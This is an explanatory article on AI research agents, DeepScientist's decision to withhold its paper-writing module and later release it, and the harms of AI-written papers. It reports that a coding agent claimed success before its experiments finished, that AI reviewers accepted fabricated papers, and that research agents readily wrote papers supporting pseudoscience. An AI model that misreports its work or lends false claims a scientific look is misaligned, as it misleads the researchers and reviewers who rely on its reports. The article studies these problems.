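# Selective open-sourcing of AI research agents

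## What does it mean to release only part of an AI research agent?

A research agent is software that uses a language model to carry out several stages of research with little human direction. Given a topic, it can search the literature, propose an idea, write and run the code that tests the idea, and draft a paper about the result. Many of these agents work on machine learning because experiments in that field are computer programs and need no laboratory. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners built one of the first agents to cover all these stages. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) puts the agent's cost at less than $15 per finished paper.

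Selective open-sourcing means that an agent's developers publish the code of some components and withhold the code of others. With research agents, the dispute is over the writing module, which turns results into a paper or report. The parts that propose ideas, run experiments and choose what to try next make up the discovery loop.

### The stages of a research agent

A hypothetical example shows how the stages fit together. A user has a short program that trains a small image classifier to recognise leaf diseases in photographs. One in five training labels is wrong, and the classifier gets 81.0% of the test photographs right. The user gives the program to an agent and asks it to find a way to make training less sensitive to wrong labels.

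The literature search takes that request and returns related papers with short summaries, usually by querying an academic search engine. For the leaf project, it finds many papers on discarding the training images that are hardest for the classifier, on the theory that those images are mislabeled.

To generate an idea, the agent next gives the language model the summaries, the starting program and a record of earlier ideas, and the model returns a structured proposal. In The AI Scientist, each proposal contains a description, an experiment plan and the model's own scores for how interesting, novel and feasible the idea is. The system then searches the literature and discards any proposal too close to existing work. Some agents search first, some propose first, and many do both. The leaf agent drops the idea of discarding images and instead proposes to keep the hard ones but give them less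 weight as training goes on.

The plan and the starting program then go into the coding and experiment stage, which produces a changed program, logs of each run and measurements. First attempts often crash, so Lu and colleagues had their system send the error message back to a coding assistant and try again, up to four times. After each experiment, the assistant wrote notes in the style of a laboratory journal and planned the next experiment. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that runs many variants of an experiment in parallel, marks the ones that fail as buggy, and builds on the most promising of the rest. In the leaf project, three runs of the new method average 81.6%.

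In the analysis stage, the agent has to decide whether that is a result. It takes in the logs and measurements and produces figures, tables and some account of what happened. A thorough agent also repeats runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) and performs ablations, which remove one ingredient of a method at a time to see whether it mattered. If runs of the unchanged leaf program already differ from one another by half a point, a gain of 0.6 points over three runs is weak evidence, and a careful researcher would run more before believing it. Whether or not the agent's notes record that caveat, the outcome goes back into the store of past ideas, where it shapes the next proposal and so closes the discovery loop.

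The write-up stage turns the notes, figures and measurements into a formatted manuscript. The AI Scientist fills in a blank conference template section by section, runs up to 20 rounds of literature search to find papers to cite, trims repetition and compiles a PDF. Its prompt tells the model to use only real experimental results and real citations, but no step of the write-up reruns an experiment. The leaf manuscript can therefore present the 0.6 points as an improvement, with an introduction, a related-work section and a neat chart, and a reader would have to check the logs to see how weak the finding is.

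The last component, in agents that have one, is a self-review, which takes the manuscript and produces scores, a list of weaknesses and a verdict of accept or reject. Yamada and colleagues combined five machine reviews into one verdict and compared the verdicts with real decisions at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. On papers from 2017 to 2024, their reviewer reached a balanced accuracy of 69%, which is the average of its hit rates on accepted and on rejected papers. Human reviewers had reached 66% in an earlier experiment at another conference. However, the automated reviewer was too lenient to be a strict filter against weak manuscripts. It would have accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR rejected, while the comparable figure for the human reviewers was 17%.

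### The agent and the base model

Most AI research agents are fairly ordinary programs that use a separate language model. The program assembles prompts (written instructions to a model), sends them to the model, reads the replies, runs any code they contain, and decides which stage comes next. The model is called the base model. It is a general-purpose language model, usually built by another company, that the agent accesses over the internet for a fee.

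One agent can call on several base models. The later AI Scientist used OpenAI's o3 to generate ideas and criticise code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write the code, OpenAI's GPT-4o to inspect figures and OpenAI's o4-mini to review the finished paper. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a user today would substitute newer ones. When Yamada and colleagues ran their system with a range of base models, their automated reviewer gave steadily higher scores to papers produced with newer models.

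An agent's developer therefore controls only part of what makes the agent work. The developer can publish or withhold the code and prompts, but has no say over the base model, which anyone with an account can ask directly to draft a paper. The base model's supplier can refuse a request or retire the model even if the agent's code is freely available.

### Code, prompts, logs, papers and weights

The developer's own share of an agent has several parts that can be released separately. The code contains the control logic. The prompts contain much of the know-how about what a good idea or a good results section looks like. Because they are plain text, a developer can print them in a paper's appendix without publishing any code, or remove them from code that is otherwise public. The logs record what happened in each run. Anyone can read the generated papers without having the system that made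 them. Sakana AI, for instance, points readers to both the code and the generated papers for both versions of its agent. A developer that trained its own model also has weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A model has open weights when anyone can download those numbers and run it.

Developers often release some parts of an agent without the others. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out at least one stage of research while choosing their own next action within it. Of these, 83% had released code, 71% had released prompts and only 38% had released the random seeds or run logs that would let an outsider reproduce a result. One system, Jr. AI Scientist, came with code but none of the other items, and another, DatawiseAgent, came with only prompts. The sample is small, and Ding and colleagues did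 not test whether the published code still runs, so the percentages are best read as a rough ordering, in which the material for running an agent is easier to get than the material for checking what it did.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) similarly divided what an AI model's developer can release into access to the model, components that help outsiders analyse its risks (such as evaluation results and descriptions of the training data), and components that help them replicate it (such as training code). She notes that these groups overlap. Under this grouping, a research agent's code and prompts mostly help outsiders replicate it, while its logs and generated papers mostly help them analyse its risks.

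### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman's main contribution was to replace the choice between "open" and "closed" with a gradient of six levels, which she drew from generative AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022. At the fully closed end, nobody outside the developer can use or inspect the system, and its existence may be secret.

Staged release means publishing a system in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four successively larger versions over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. The method works only if nothing leaks before its planned release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

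Two further levels keep the software on the developer's servers. Users of a hosted service type requests into a web page or chat window, while an application programming interface (API) lets their own programs send the requests, which suits research better. In both cases the developer can log what users do, limit how much they use the software and cut them off. The developer could let a hosted research agent run a user's experiments and return the measurements, but not draft the manuscript.

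The fifth level is the downloadable system. Users run their own copy, so they can study it closely. They can also disable its safety controls without the developer knowing. The sixth level is fully open, with every component available to everyone.

Gated access, which lets only approved users obtain or run a system, can apply to a hosted service, an API or a download. It is most enforceable when the developer hosts the system and can revoke an account, but an approved user who has downloaded a copy can pass it to a colleague. Solaiman still considers gated access a useful but unreliable barrier.

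Every level of release has drawbacks. Most of these systems are dual use, meaning that people can use them for good or harm, and each step towards openness makes harm harder to control. Each step also lets more outsiders audit the system and reduces the control held by the few companies that can afford to build one. Selective open-sourcing tries to avoid this trade-off by releasing some components and withholding others. Solaiman separates downloadable systems from fully open ones mainly by whether the developer has held components back, so a partly released agent counts as downloadable in her scheme. Judged separately, its components fall at two levels, with the discovery loop near the open end and the writing module fully closed.

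### What counts as open source

The gradient describes what outsiders can obtain, while a licence governs what they may do with it. The term "open source" has a stricter meaning than everyday use suggests, which is that the licence lets anyone use, change and share the code for any purpose. The usual reference is *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) of the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves licences. Of its ten criteria, the fifth forbids a licence from discriminating against any person or group, and the sixth forbids it from restricting use in any field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research.

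With a use-restricted licence, a developer publishes the code but forbids some uses or imposes duties such as disclosure. A licence that bans weapons research, for example, fails the sixth criterion because it restricts a field of endeavour, even if the ban is sensible. The Open Source Initiative accepts this consequence: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Its reasons are partly practical. It wants to draw in as many contributors as possible and to stop licensors from shutting out commercial users, and its definition makes no exception for restrictions with better motives.

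Code that a developer never distributes cannot be open source, but withholding it does not affect the licence on the code that the developer does distribute. A discovery loop under an approved licence is open source even if its companion writing module stays private, though the agent as a whole is not. The free-software movement, which is older and often stricter, also leaves some room for omitting features. The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* rejects any licence that limits what users do with a program, yet holds that programmers have no obligation to write features that lend themselves to uses they disapprove of. That passage concerns features nobody has written, which is not quite the same as writing a feature and keeping it private.

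The bar is higher for AI models, since a model's weights are of limited use to someone who wants to know how they were produced. The Open Source Initiative's separate definition for AI requires freedom to use the system for any purpose and publication of the parameters, the code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data. Open weights alone therefore do not qualify. Solaiman lists the language model BLOOM as fully open because its makers published all its components. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, however, the Open Source Initiative judged that BLOOM, whose licence forbids certain uses, would probably qualify only if its legal terms changed.

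### The policy in question

In September 2025 a team at Westlake University in China announced that it would open-source its research agent selectively. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) said they would publish the components that drive discovery but withhold the module that analyses results and writes them up, to prevent the automatic production of "seemingly credible but scientifically unverified papers". They also planned to release the published components under a use-restricted licence, so even these would not be open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The best argument for the policy is that a writing module lets a careless user, or a paper mill (a business that produces and sells fabricated or worthless research papers), turn unchecked results into convincing manuscripts with almost no effort. An honest researcher who lacks the module loses only some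 convenience. The best argument against it is that anyone can already ask a base model to write a paper, so the marginal risk of releasing the module (the harm added beyond what people could already do without it) is small. On this view, withholding the module mainly stops outsiders from studying and improving the part that most needs scrutiny.

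## What did the DeepScientist team withhold, and did the decision last?

The DeepScientist team planned to withhold the last of the system's three stages, a module that ran follow-up experiments and wrote papers. The decision lasted until March 2026, when the same project released free software that does both jobs, apparently without explaining the change.

### How DeepScientist chooses what to test

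DeepScientist starts from a published method that performs among the best on some task, and tries to beat it. Weng and colleagues describe this as a search through all possible methods. Each method I has a true value f(I), which in practice is its score on a benchmark, and the system looks for the method with the highest value. Measuring f(I) for a single method means writing code and running a full experiment, so the team borrowed from Bayesian optimisation, a family of techniques for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or computation to measure. These techniques use an easily computed estimate of the function, called the surrogate, to choose which measurements to make.

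The first stage, Strategize & Hypothesize, draws on a database of human papers and code and all the system's earlier attempts. The base model looks for weaknesses in the current best method and proposes ideas for fixing them. A language model acting as a reviewer then scores each idea from 0 to 100 on utility, quality and exploration value (how much the system might learn by trying something unfamiliar). These scores serve as the surrogate. Each idea costs about $5 in fees to the base model's supplier.

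The second stage, Implement & Verify, tests the idea with the highest total under this rule:

score = w₁ × utility + w₂ × quality + κ × exploration

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much weight the system gives to how good an idea already looks, and κ (kappa) sets how much it gives to how unfamiliar the idea is. The team set all three to 1, so the rule simply adds up the scores. An idea with 80 for utility, 75 for quality and 20 for exploration gets 175. It loses to a less promising but more unusual idea with 60, 55 and 70, which gets 185.

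DeepScientist uses a version of the upper confidence bound, a classic rule for deciding when to try an uncertain option. The classic rule derives its exploration term from a statistical measure of uncertainty, but DeepScientist uses a score from a language model, so the original's mathematical guarantees do not automatically carry over.

Once the system has picked an idea, a coding agent copies the existing method's code into an isolated folder, adds the idea and runs the experiment. An attempt costs about $20 and takes roughly an hour on a graphics processor (GPU). DeepScientist then reruns the main script itself, because the coding agent often reported success too early. About half of the first attempts had failed to finish.

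The third stage, Analyze & Report, which the team decided to withhold, starts only when an idea beats the existing method. Several agents design and run further experiments, such as ablations and tests on new datasets. Another agent then gathers the results and writes a paper. The stage costs about $150 per successful idea, with $100 for the experiments and $50 for the report.

### From 5,000 ideas to 21 advances

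The team ran DeepScientist for about a month on 16 GPUs, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus for code. It worked on three machine learning tasks, and very few of its ideas survived.

| Task | Ideas proposed | Ideas tested | Ideas that beat the existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 |
| Finding which agent in a group caused a failure | 1,077 | 196 | 12 |
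| Speeding up a language model's output | 1,330 | 312 | 2 |
| Total | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 |

About 2% of the tested ideas worked. Human experts reviewed 300 of the failures and found that coding errors had ended about 60% of them early. Most of the rest ran properly but either didn't improve results or made them worse.

To check whether the scoring rule helped, the team also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, and almost none succeeded. This is good evidence for the rule on failure-finding, where about 6% of the selected ideas worked. On the other two tasks, only about 1% of the selected ideas worked, so 100 random ideas would probably have produced at most one success even if the rule made no difference.

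The gains varied widely. On one part of the failure-finding benchmark, accuracy rose from 16.67% to 47.46%. The best text detector raised AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) from 0.800 to 0.863 and took about half as long per text. Language-model speed rose only slightly, from 190.25 to 193.90 tokens (word fragments) per second.

Weng and colleagues call the system fully autonomous, but people reproduced the three starting methods by hand, and three experts supervised the runs behind these results, checked the outputs and filtered out hallucinations. A user who downloaded the same code and ran it unsupervised could expect worse results.

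The whole project cost about $100,000. Even if the system had written up all 21 successful ideas, the reports would have cost about $1,050, or 1% of the total. Nearly all the money went to finding results worth reporting, and a user who does not care whether a result is sound can skip most of that expense.

### How good the papers were

The system produced five complete papers, and the team had them reviewed in two ways. The first reviewer was DeepReviewer, an AI system that three of the team's members had helped build. It would have accepted three of the five papers and none of 28 public papers from five other research agents. Weng and colleagues warn that the public papers may have been curated, and so may not show what those agents normally produce.

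For the second review, three researchers read each paper independently, spending an average of 55 minutes on it. Two had reviewed for ICLR, and the conference had once invited the third to be an area chair, a senior role overseeing reviewers. They used ICLR's scale, on which 5 means borderline reject and 6 borderline accept. The five papers averaged 5.00, compared with 5.08 for all submissions to ICLR 2025. The best two averaged 5.67, still below borderline accept. DeepReviewer had given the same papers an average of 5.90, so the 60% acceptance figure probably overstates their quality.

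The detailed scores are more relevant to the decision to withhold the third stage. On a four-point scale, the papers scored higher than the average ICLR submission for presentation (2.53 against 2.36) but lower for soundness (2.27 against 2.59) and contribution (2.40 against 2.62). The sample was small, with five papers and three reviewers, and different people scored the ICLR submissions. Still, the scores fit the team's stated worry about papers that read better than average but are less sound.

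The reviewers' written comments also suggest that the Analyze & Report stage was better at reporting than at analysing. The reviewers praised the ideas as novel, but complained that the papers tested them on too few standard benchmarks, left out important comparisons and lacked ablations. Those tasks belong to the analysis half of the stage.

### The policy of September 2025

The paper appeared on 30 September 2025 with an ethics statement covering two risks. One was dangerous research, such as work on toxins or malicious software, which the team relied largely on the base models to refuse. The other was harm to the academic literature.

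On the second danger, Weng and colleagues noted that people had rigorously checked all the code and findings in the DeepScientist paper, but that other users might not do the same. The team therefore kept Analyze & Report private. It was willing to publish the discovery components because it judged that their likely benefits outweighed their risks.

The worry was reasonable, but it supports withholding less than the team planned to. The argument doesn't count against releasing the agents that run ablations and try new datasets. A careful user with only the first two stages would learn that an idea had beaten the old method, but would then have to arrange every further check. The ethics statement gives no reason for withholding these analysis agents along with the writing agent. There may have been a practical one, since they all used the same tools and separating them would have taken some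 work.

The team planned to base its use-restricted licence on the MIT licence, which is short and very permissive and whose main condition is that users keep the copyright notice. The team would add a ban on harmful research and a requirement that a human user supervise the system's entire operation and take full responsibility for its outputs.

The supervision rule went further than withholding the module in one respect, because it would also have covered someone who attached a different writing tool to the discovery loop. But it would have been hard to enforce, because DeepScientist can run for weeks, the team did not define how much attention counts as supervision, and a journal editor cannot tell from a finished paper whether anyone supervised the run.

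Other material from the same period fits the policy less well. In the abstract on the paper's preprint page, Weng and colleagues promised to open-source "all experimental logs and system code", which on a plain reading includes the third stage, though this may just have been loose wording. The paper's appendix also links to three of the generated papers, which the team had posted as public preprints. Posting them is consistent with the policy if people had verified them first, as the team maintains in the ethics statement.

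CycleResearcher, an earlier system for writing research papers, is harder to reconcile with it. Three of the DeepScientist researchers were in the group that built CycleResearcher, and Weng and colleagues linked to its code from DeepScientist's GitHub page while withholding DeepScientist's own paper writer. The team may have thought the older system too weak to matter. DeepReviewer gave its papers an average score of 3.75, well below DeepScientist's 5.90.

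### A release in phases

Even the parts that the team meant to publish were not available at once. In the project's README, the introductory page that accompanies code on GitHub, Weng and colleagues laid out a plan in four phases:

1. A small group of users would apply for access and help to refine the system.
2. The team would open-source the "foundational components", so that others could start to build their own versions.
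3. It would publish all of the roughly 5,000 hypotheses and 1,100 experiment logs, some time after November 2025.
4. After long-term testing to prevent harm to human research, it would release the core architecture's source code.

The lead author, Yixuan Weng, added in personal comments that Weng was "still not entirely certain" that DeepScientist's benefits to academia outweighed its risks, and would open-source it only once it was safe enough. The team had been less doubtful in the ethics statement, where it concluded that the discovery components would do more good than harm. Weng also wrote that almost everyone in the community was impatient for the code, and that a phased release would let people try the system earlier.

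The second phase delivered less than its name suggests. The team marked it as complete after opening a website and publishing a command-line client (a program that users control by typing commands) for the first 30 invited users. According to the documentation on the team's GitHub account, ResearAI's *DeepScientist CLI Tool*, the client was only for people who already had an access token from the project's website. The installer checked the token against the team's server. Users could then submit a project, follow its progress, read the findings and export the data, but none of the listed commands drafted a paper.

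The client's code was public, but the system behind it was a hosted service with gated access. This was a tighter control than withholding one module.

The selective release may therefore never have happened as announced. There is no sign that the team published the discovery loop's full source code without the writing module. It seems that outsiders could download neither for most of the six months, and that both then came out together. The episode thus provides no evidence on whether publishing only a discovery loop leads to fewer bad papers than publishing a whole agent.

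### The release of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 the project released version 1.5 of DeepScientist, a package that users install on their own computers. Weng and colleagues advertised a 15-minute setup and listed writing among the main features. The software could produce figures, reports and paper drafts and compile them into PDFs, and the README displayed two generated papers as examples. The README no longer included the four-phase plan.

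The special licence was also gone. Version 1.5 came under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence whose conditions mostly concern keeping copyright notices and marking changed files. The ban on harmful research and the duty of supervision were no longer legal terms.

A small part of the second idea remains in the README for version 1.6.0, which Pkg Stats' *@researai/deepscientist* reproduces from npm, a public registry of software packages. The developers, three of whom had worked on the original paper, ask users to cite DeepScientist and disclose any meaningful help from AI. They call this a strong request and "not an extra software license condition". They also suggest an acknowledgment for users to paste into their papers, in which the human authors accept responsibility for the claims and results. In 2025 the team had planned to make that responsibility a legal requirement.

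| | Plan of September 2025 | Software of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery loop | Publish | Public |
| Follow-up experiments | Withhold | Public |
| Paper writing | Withhold | Public |
| Licence | MIT with added conditions | Apache 2.0 |
| Harmful research | Licence forbids it | No licence term |
| Human supervision | Licence requires it | Users can step in at any time but need not |
| Disclosure of AI help | No stated rule | Request only |

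By version 1.6.0 the developers were presenting the writing features as an advantage over their rivals. The README compares DeepScientist with 13 other research systems, and only DeepScientist has a tick in the column for figures, peer review and rebuttals (authors' replies to reviewers).

### Is it the same module?

The 2026 software performs the same tasks as the withheld stage, but it may not contain the withheld code. It relies heavily on instruction files, which are plain-text directions for a language model on how to do a particular kind of task. Tessl's *ResearAI/DeepScientist*, a catalogue of these files, has 22 entries for the project. One named "write" covers drafting papers and reports, and another, "analysis-campaign", covers ablations, robustness checks and error analysis, so both halves of Analyze & Report have a public counterpart. Other files cover outlines, figures, reviews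 and rebuttals.

The best evidence of a direct link is a line in the "write" file. As quoted by RuleSkill, another catalogue, the file "intentionally absorbs the strongest old DeepScientist writing discipline". A copy in a different project, which skills.sh's *ds-write* (2026) first recorded on 6 May, lists the parts of this discipline: assembling evidence, planning the storyline, drafting, checking citations, preparing figures, self-review, visual proofreading and a final check before submission. This suggests that the team reused its earlier methods. But "old DeepScientist" could refer to the 2025 system or a more recent version, and the 2025 module's code is not available for comparison.

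Whatever its origin, the "write" file addresses the problem that led to the original policy. The long version, which SkillsMP's *write* reproduces, requires the agent to keep a ledger linking the paper's claims to evidence and to take references from real databases instead of the model's memory. One rule reads: "Never make an unsupported claim sound more convincing." If evidence is missing, the agent has to obtain it, narrow the claim or flag the gap. Software also checks for missing sections and unfinished analyses before the agent can label a manuscript ready for submission.

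These rules may well improve an honest user's papers. They do much less to stop a dishonest user, who can delete any of them from a text file, as the Apache licence permits. The same file contains a long guide to making a draft read like a paper that a leading conference would choose for a talk, with ICLR's 2026 template as the default for machine-learning papers. Another check removes phrases such as "the user requested" and "the agent" from the manuscript, which is ordinary tidying but also removes clues that software wrote the text.

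The team does not seem to have publicly explained why it changed its policy. In the READMEs for versions 1.5 and 1.6.0, it mentions neither the old policy nor a reason for dropping it. ICLR accepted the DeepScientist paper for its 2026 conference, and in the revised abstract Weng and colleagues left out the earlier promise to release logs and code. It is unclear whether they kept the ethics statement in the final paper.

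Competition is one possible explanation. The comparison in the version 1.6.0 README includes eight other open-source systems that cover the whole research process, so withholding the writing module may have seemed pointless by then. However, three of the eight, Agent Laboratory and the two versions of The AI Scientist, were already public when the team announced its policy. The team may instead have decided that evidence checks inside the software were a better safeguard than secrecy. If so, it still considered those checks unfinished, since the roadmap that Pkg Stats reproduces lists less fabrication and fewer hallucinations among planned improvements.

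## How much harm do automatically written papers do?

Weng and colleagues withheld their writing module because they believed software-written papers would damage the academic literature. Papers drafted with AI already strain peer review, and some probably get weak findings into journals. But there is little evidence that publicly released research agents caused these problems. Most of the measured damage occurred before such agents were widely available.

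Automatically written papers can waste reviewers' time, add false findings to the literature, or make a researcher's publication record overstate what they have achieved. Releasing a writing module could add to each of these harms, but only under certain conditions.

### Reviewers' time

A bad paper takes up reviewers' time even if they reject it. Releasing a writing module adds to this burden only if drafting partly limits how many papers people submit and the module speeds up drafting more than an ordinary chatbot already does.

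Drafting does seem to limit how many papers researchers post. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and used the differences in word choice to build a detector of AI-assisted text. They counted an author as a language model user from the first paper the detector flagged. Compared with similar authors who had no flagged papers, these users then posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% more on SSRN (social sciences).

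Much of this extra output may be sound work. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43.0% and 89.3% depending on the server, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. We would expect this pattern if the models mainly made it easier to write in a second language. The estimates may also be too high, because an author who is entering a productive period gives the detector more papers to flag. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not established cause and effect.

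Machine-learning conferences have grown far faster than this. The figures for ICLR, which takes submissions in the autumn before each conference, are the most striking:

| Conference | Submissions | Increase on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7,243 | |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 60% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 68% |
| ICLR 2027 | about 60,000 | about 207% |

The first count comes from Kusumegi and colleagues, the second from the slides of NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), and the third from *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). The last count is less reliable. It comes from a social media post by the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026), who attached a screenshot of a message in which another researcher put the total above all previous ICLR conferences combined. It may include incomplete submissions, which the 2026 count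 leaves out. Even after a large correction, the increase would be very large.

The two other leading machine-learning conferences are also under pressure. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when the conference needed 20,518 reviewers, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML 2026 had 24,661 submissions, according to *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026). Bekkerman, Li and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) that the number of computer science and physics papers on arXiv had been growing for years and grew faster after 2022. Their data end in 2025, before the latest surge at ICLR.

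The imbalance between someone who generates papers and the people who have to review them depends partly on how much a paper costs to generate. Lu and colleagues put the cost at $15 per paper in 2024. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of $2.33 for a paper that an agent running on GPT-4o produced in about 19 minutes, and estimates that software to submit the paper would add less than a dollar. GPT-4o is an old model, so a user today might pay more or less, but $3.33 in total is a reasonable figure for a cheap paper.

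ICLR 2026 collected 76,139 reviews for its 19,525 submissions, or 3.9 per paper. The researchers who reviewed DeepScientist's papers took 55 minutes each on average. At that pace, reviewing a submission takes about 3.6 hours of expert time. Assuming an hour is worth $50, the reviews cost about $180, more than 50 times the $3.33 cost of the paper. Someone who spent $3,330 on 1,000 such papers and submitted them would use up nearly 3,600 hours of reviewers' time, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

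That calculation assumes the author does not care whether the results are true. DeepScientist's successful ideas cost an average of nearly $4,800 each, over 25 times the cost of reviewing a paper.

Reviewers can save time by handing their work to AI as well. An analysis described in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. But this may make the review process easier to fool. Liu and colleagues cite an adversarial test, *BadScientist*, in which AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%.

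Liu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how authors and reviewers might affect each other. Authors in the model choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful reading and a quick check of surface features. More acceptance-oriented papers increase the reviewing load, which makes quick checks more tempting, and quick checks make acceptance-oriented work more rewarding. If both effects are strong enough, the community can settle into a self-sustaining state of either careful or shallow reviewing. The shallow state is hard to reform because an author or reviewer who changes alone ends up worse off. The numbers in the model are illustrative, so it gives no estimate of how close any real conference is to the shallow state.

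### False findings

A false paper misleads people only if it gets past reviewers or if readers trust it without review. A released writing module is responsible for that harm only if the author would have failed to publish the false finding without it.

The best-documented surge of weak findings concerns NHANES, a survey that tracks the health of the US population through interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Its data are free to download, and the 2021–2023 round covers over 700 variables. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used the survey to link a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition, such as depression. They found 341 in 147 journals. An average of 4 a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82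 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Papers like these can mislead even when each one reports its own calculation correctly. If researchers test enough factors against depression, some will look significant by chance, so statisticians require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for this to 28 papers that each reported an association with depression from a different analysis of NHANES data. Only 13 of the 28 findings remained significant. The other 15 may still be true, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the papers suggest. The correction may have been too lenient, because it counted only published associations, and nobody knows how many others the researchers tested and dropped.

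Some authors also appeared to have chosen their data selectively. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, 10 used only some of the available survey years. Two of them studied the measure's link to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020.

Other work suggests the pattern is broader. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES papers that repeated an analysis of the same factor and condition. Their yearly number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. The GRADE Working Group's *AI-Assisted Paper Mills Are Flooding Health Research Databases* (2026) summarises a study of 36 health datasets by Spick and colleagues, who used publication trends from before 2023 to forecast later ones. Nine datasets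 attracted so many more papers than forecast that the team considered them likely targets of exploitation.

However, the NHANES surge is poor evidence against releasing a writing module. The number of papers had already risen about eightfold in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Free code libraries for downloading and analysing the survey data were available by then, so a user could run through hundreds of combinations of variables and write up whichever ones looked significant. The main flaw in these papers came from that search, which a research agent would do in its discovery loop, and worse writing would not have fixed it.

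A broader study of the literature gives limited reassurance. Bekkerman and colleagues analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines and found little sign of broad deterioration. Of 14,484 common English words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish", but the variety of vocabulary, the density of technical terms and the structure of papers mostly continued along earlier trends. These are all measures of form, so a false paper with a standard layout and plenty of technical terms would do well on every one of them.

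Kusumegi and colleagues came closer to measuring quality. Among papers with no sign of AI assistance, those written in more complex language were more likely to get into a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, those in more complex language were less likely to. The team found the same reversal in human experts' scores for submissions to ICLR 2024. They concluded that polished prose is no longer a sign of good work, which supports Weng and colleagues' fear of papers that are convincing but unsound. It also suggests that the prose did not simply fool reviewers, since they gave the more elaborate AI-assisted papers lower marks. Those papers date from 2023 and 2024, and flaws in papers written with newer models may be harder to spot.

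#### Agents and pseudoscience

Research agents can also write up claims that no competent scientist would take seriously. In *PseudoBench* (2026), researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two Chinese universities tested how readily agents do so. The team collected 8,484 items from Wikipedia's material on pseudoscience and a Chinese forum for fringe theories, and kept 200 of the most absurd, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine. Each claim came with some supposed evidence. They then told seven agents to plan a study supporting each claim, carry it out and write the paper.

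A language model graded every paper on 14 criteria in three groups: how much it looked like a proper paper, how closely it stuck to the claim, and how persuasively it made the claim look scientific. The team averaged the three groups into a hazard score from 0 to 100, and defined resistance as 100 minus that score. The most resistant agent had a resistance score of only 27.4.

The hazard score includes the paper's formal quality, so this number is not a refusal rate. An agent that wrote a perfect paper refuting the claim would still score only about 67 for resistance. Five of the seven agents never refused a task, and the other two refused 3% and 4% of the time. When agents did write a paper, they rejected or reversed the claim in 1.5% to 13.4% of cases. The agents took between 210 and 835 seconds per paper on average.

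When the team gave one agent, OpenAI's Codex, a neutral prompt that did not ask it to support the claim, the share of papers that rejected the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%. The main result therefore mostly shows that agents will obey a user who wants a false paper. The neutral test is more relevant to careless users, and its result is still worrying because about half of the papers at least partly supported the nonsensical claim they started from.

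Withholding a research agent's writing module would do little about this problem. *PseudoBench* tested four general-purpose tools, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which had an average hazard score of about 79, and three specialised research agents, which averaged about 78. Six of the seven ran on the same base model, GPT-5.4, which probably explains some of the similarity. The team did not submit the papers anywhere, so *PseudoBench* measures what agents will write but not how much of it a journal would publish.

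### Inflated credentials

A paper can advance someone's career without persuading any scientists if a venue publishes it and an employer or funder counts publications or citations without reading the papers. A writing module helps with this if it produces a paper that a venue will accept.

The standard example is SCIgen, a program that strings together random computer science papers, complete with figures and citations. Three MIT graduate students wrote it in 2005 to expose publishers' weak quality control. *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* (Physics Today, 2014) reports that the computer scientist Cyril Labbé later found SCIgen papers in the databases of two major publishers, Springer and IEEE, which then began removing about 120 papers.

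SCIgen is effectively a freely available writing module with no research behind it, so its record helps show what releasing such a module can do. Guillaume Cabanac and Labbé made the first systematic count in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021). They studied 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers and estimated that there were 75 per million computing papers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34. They were still distributing the other 197 without warning, and sometimes charging for them.

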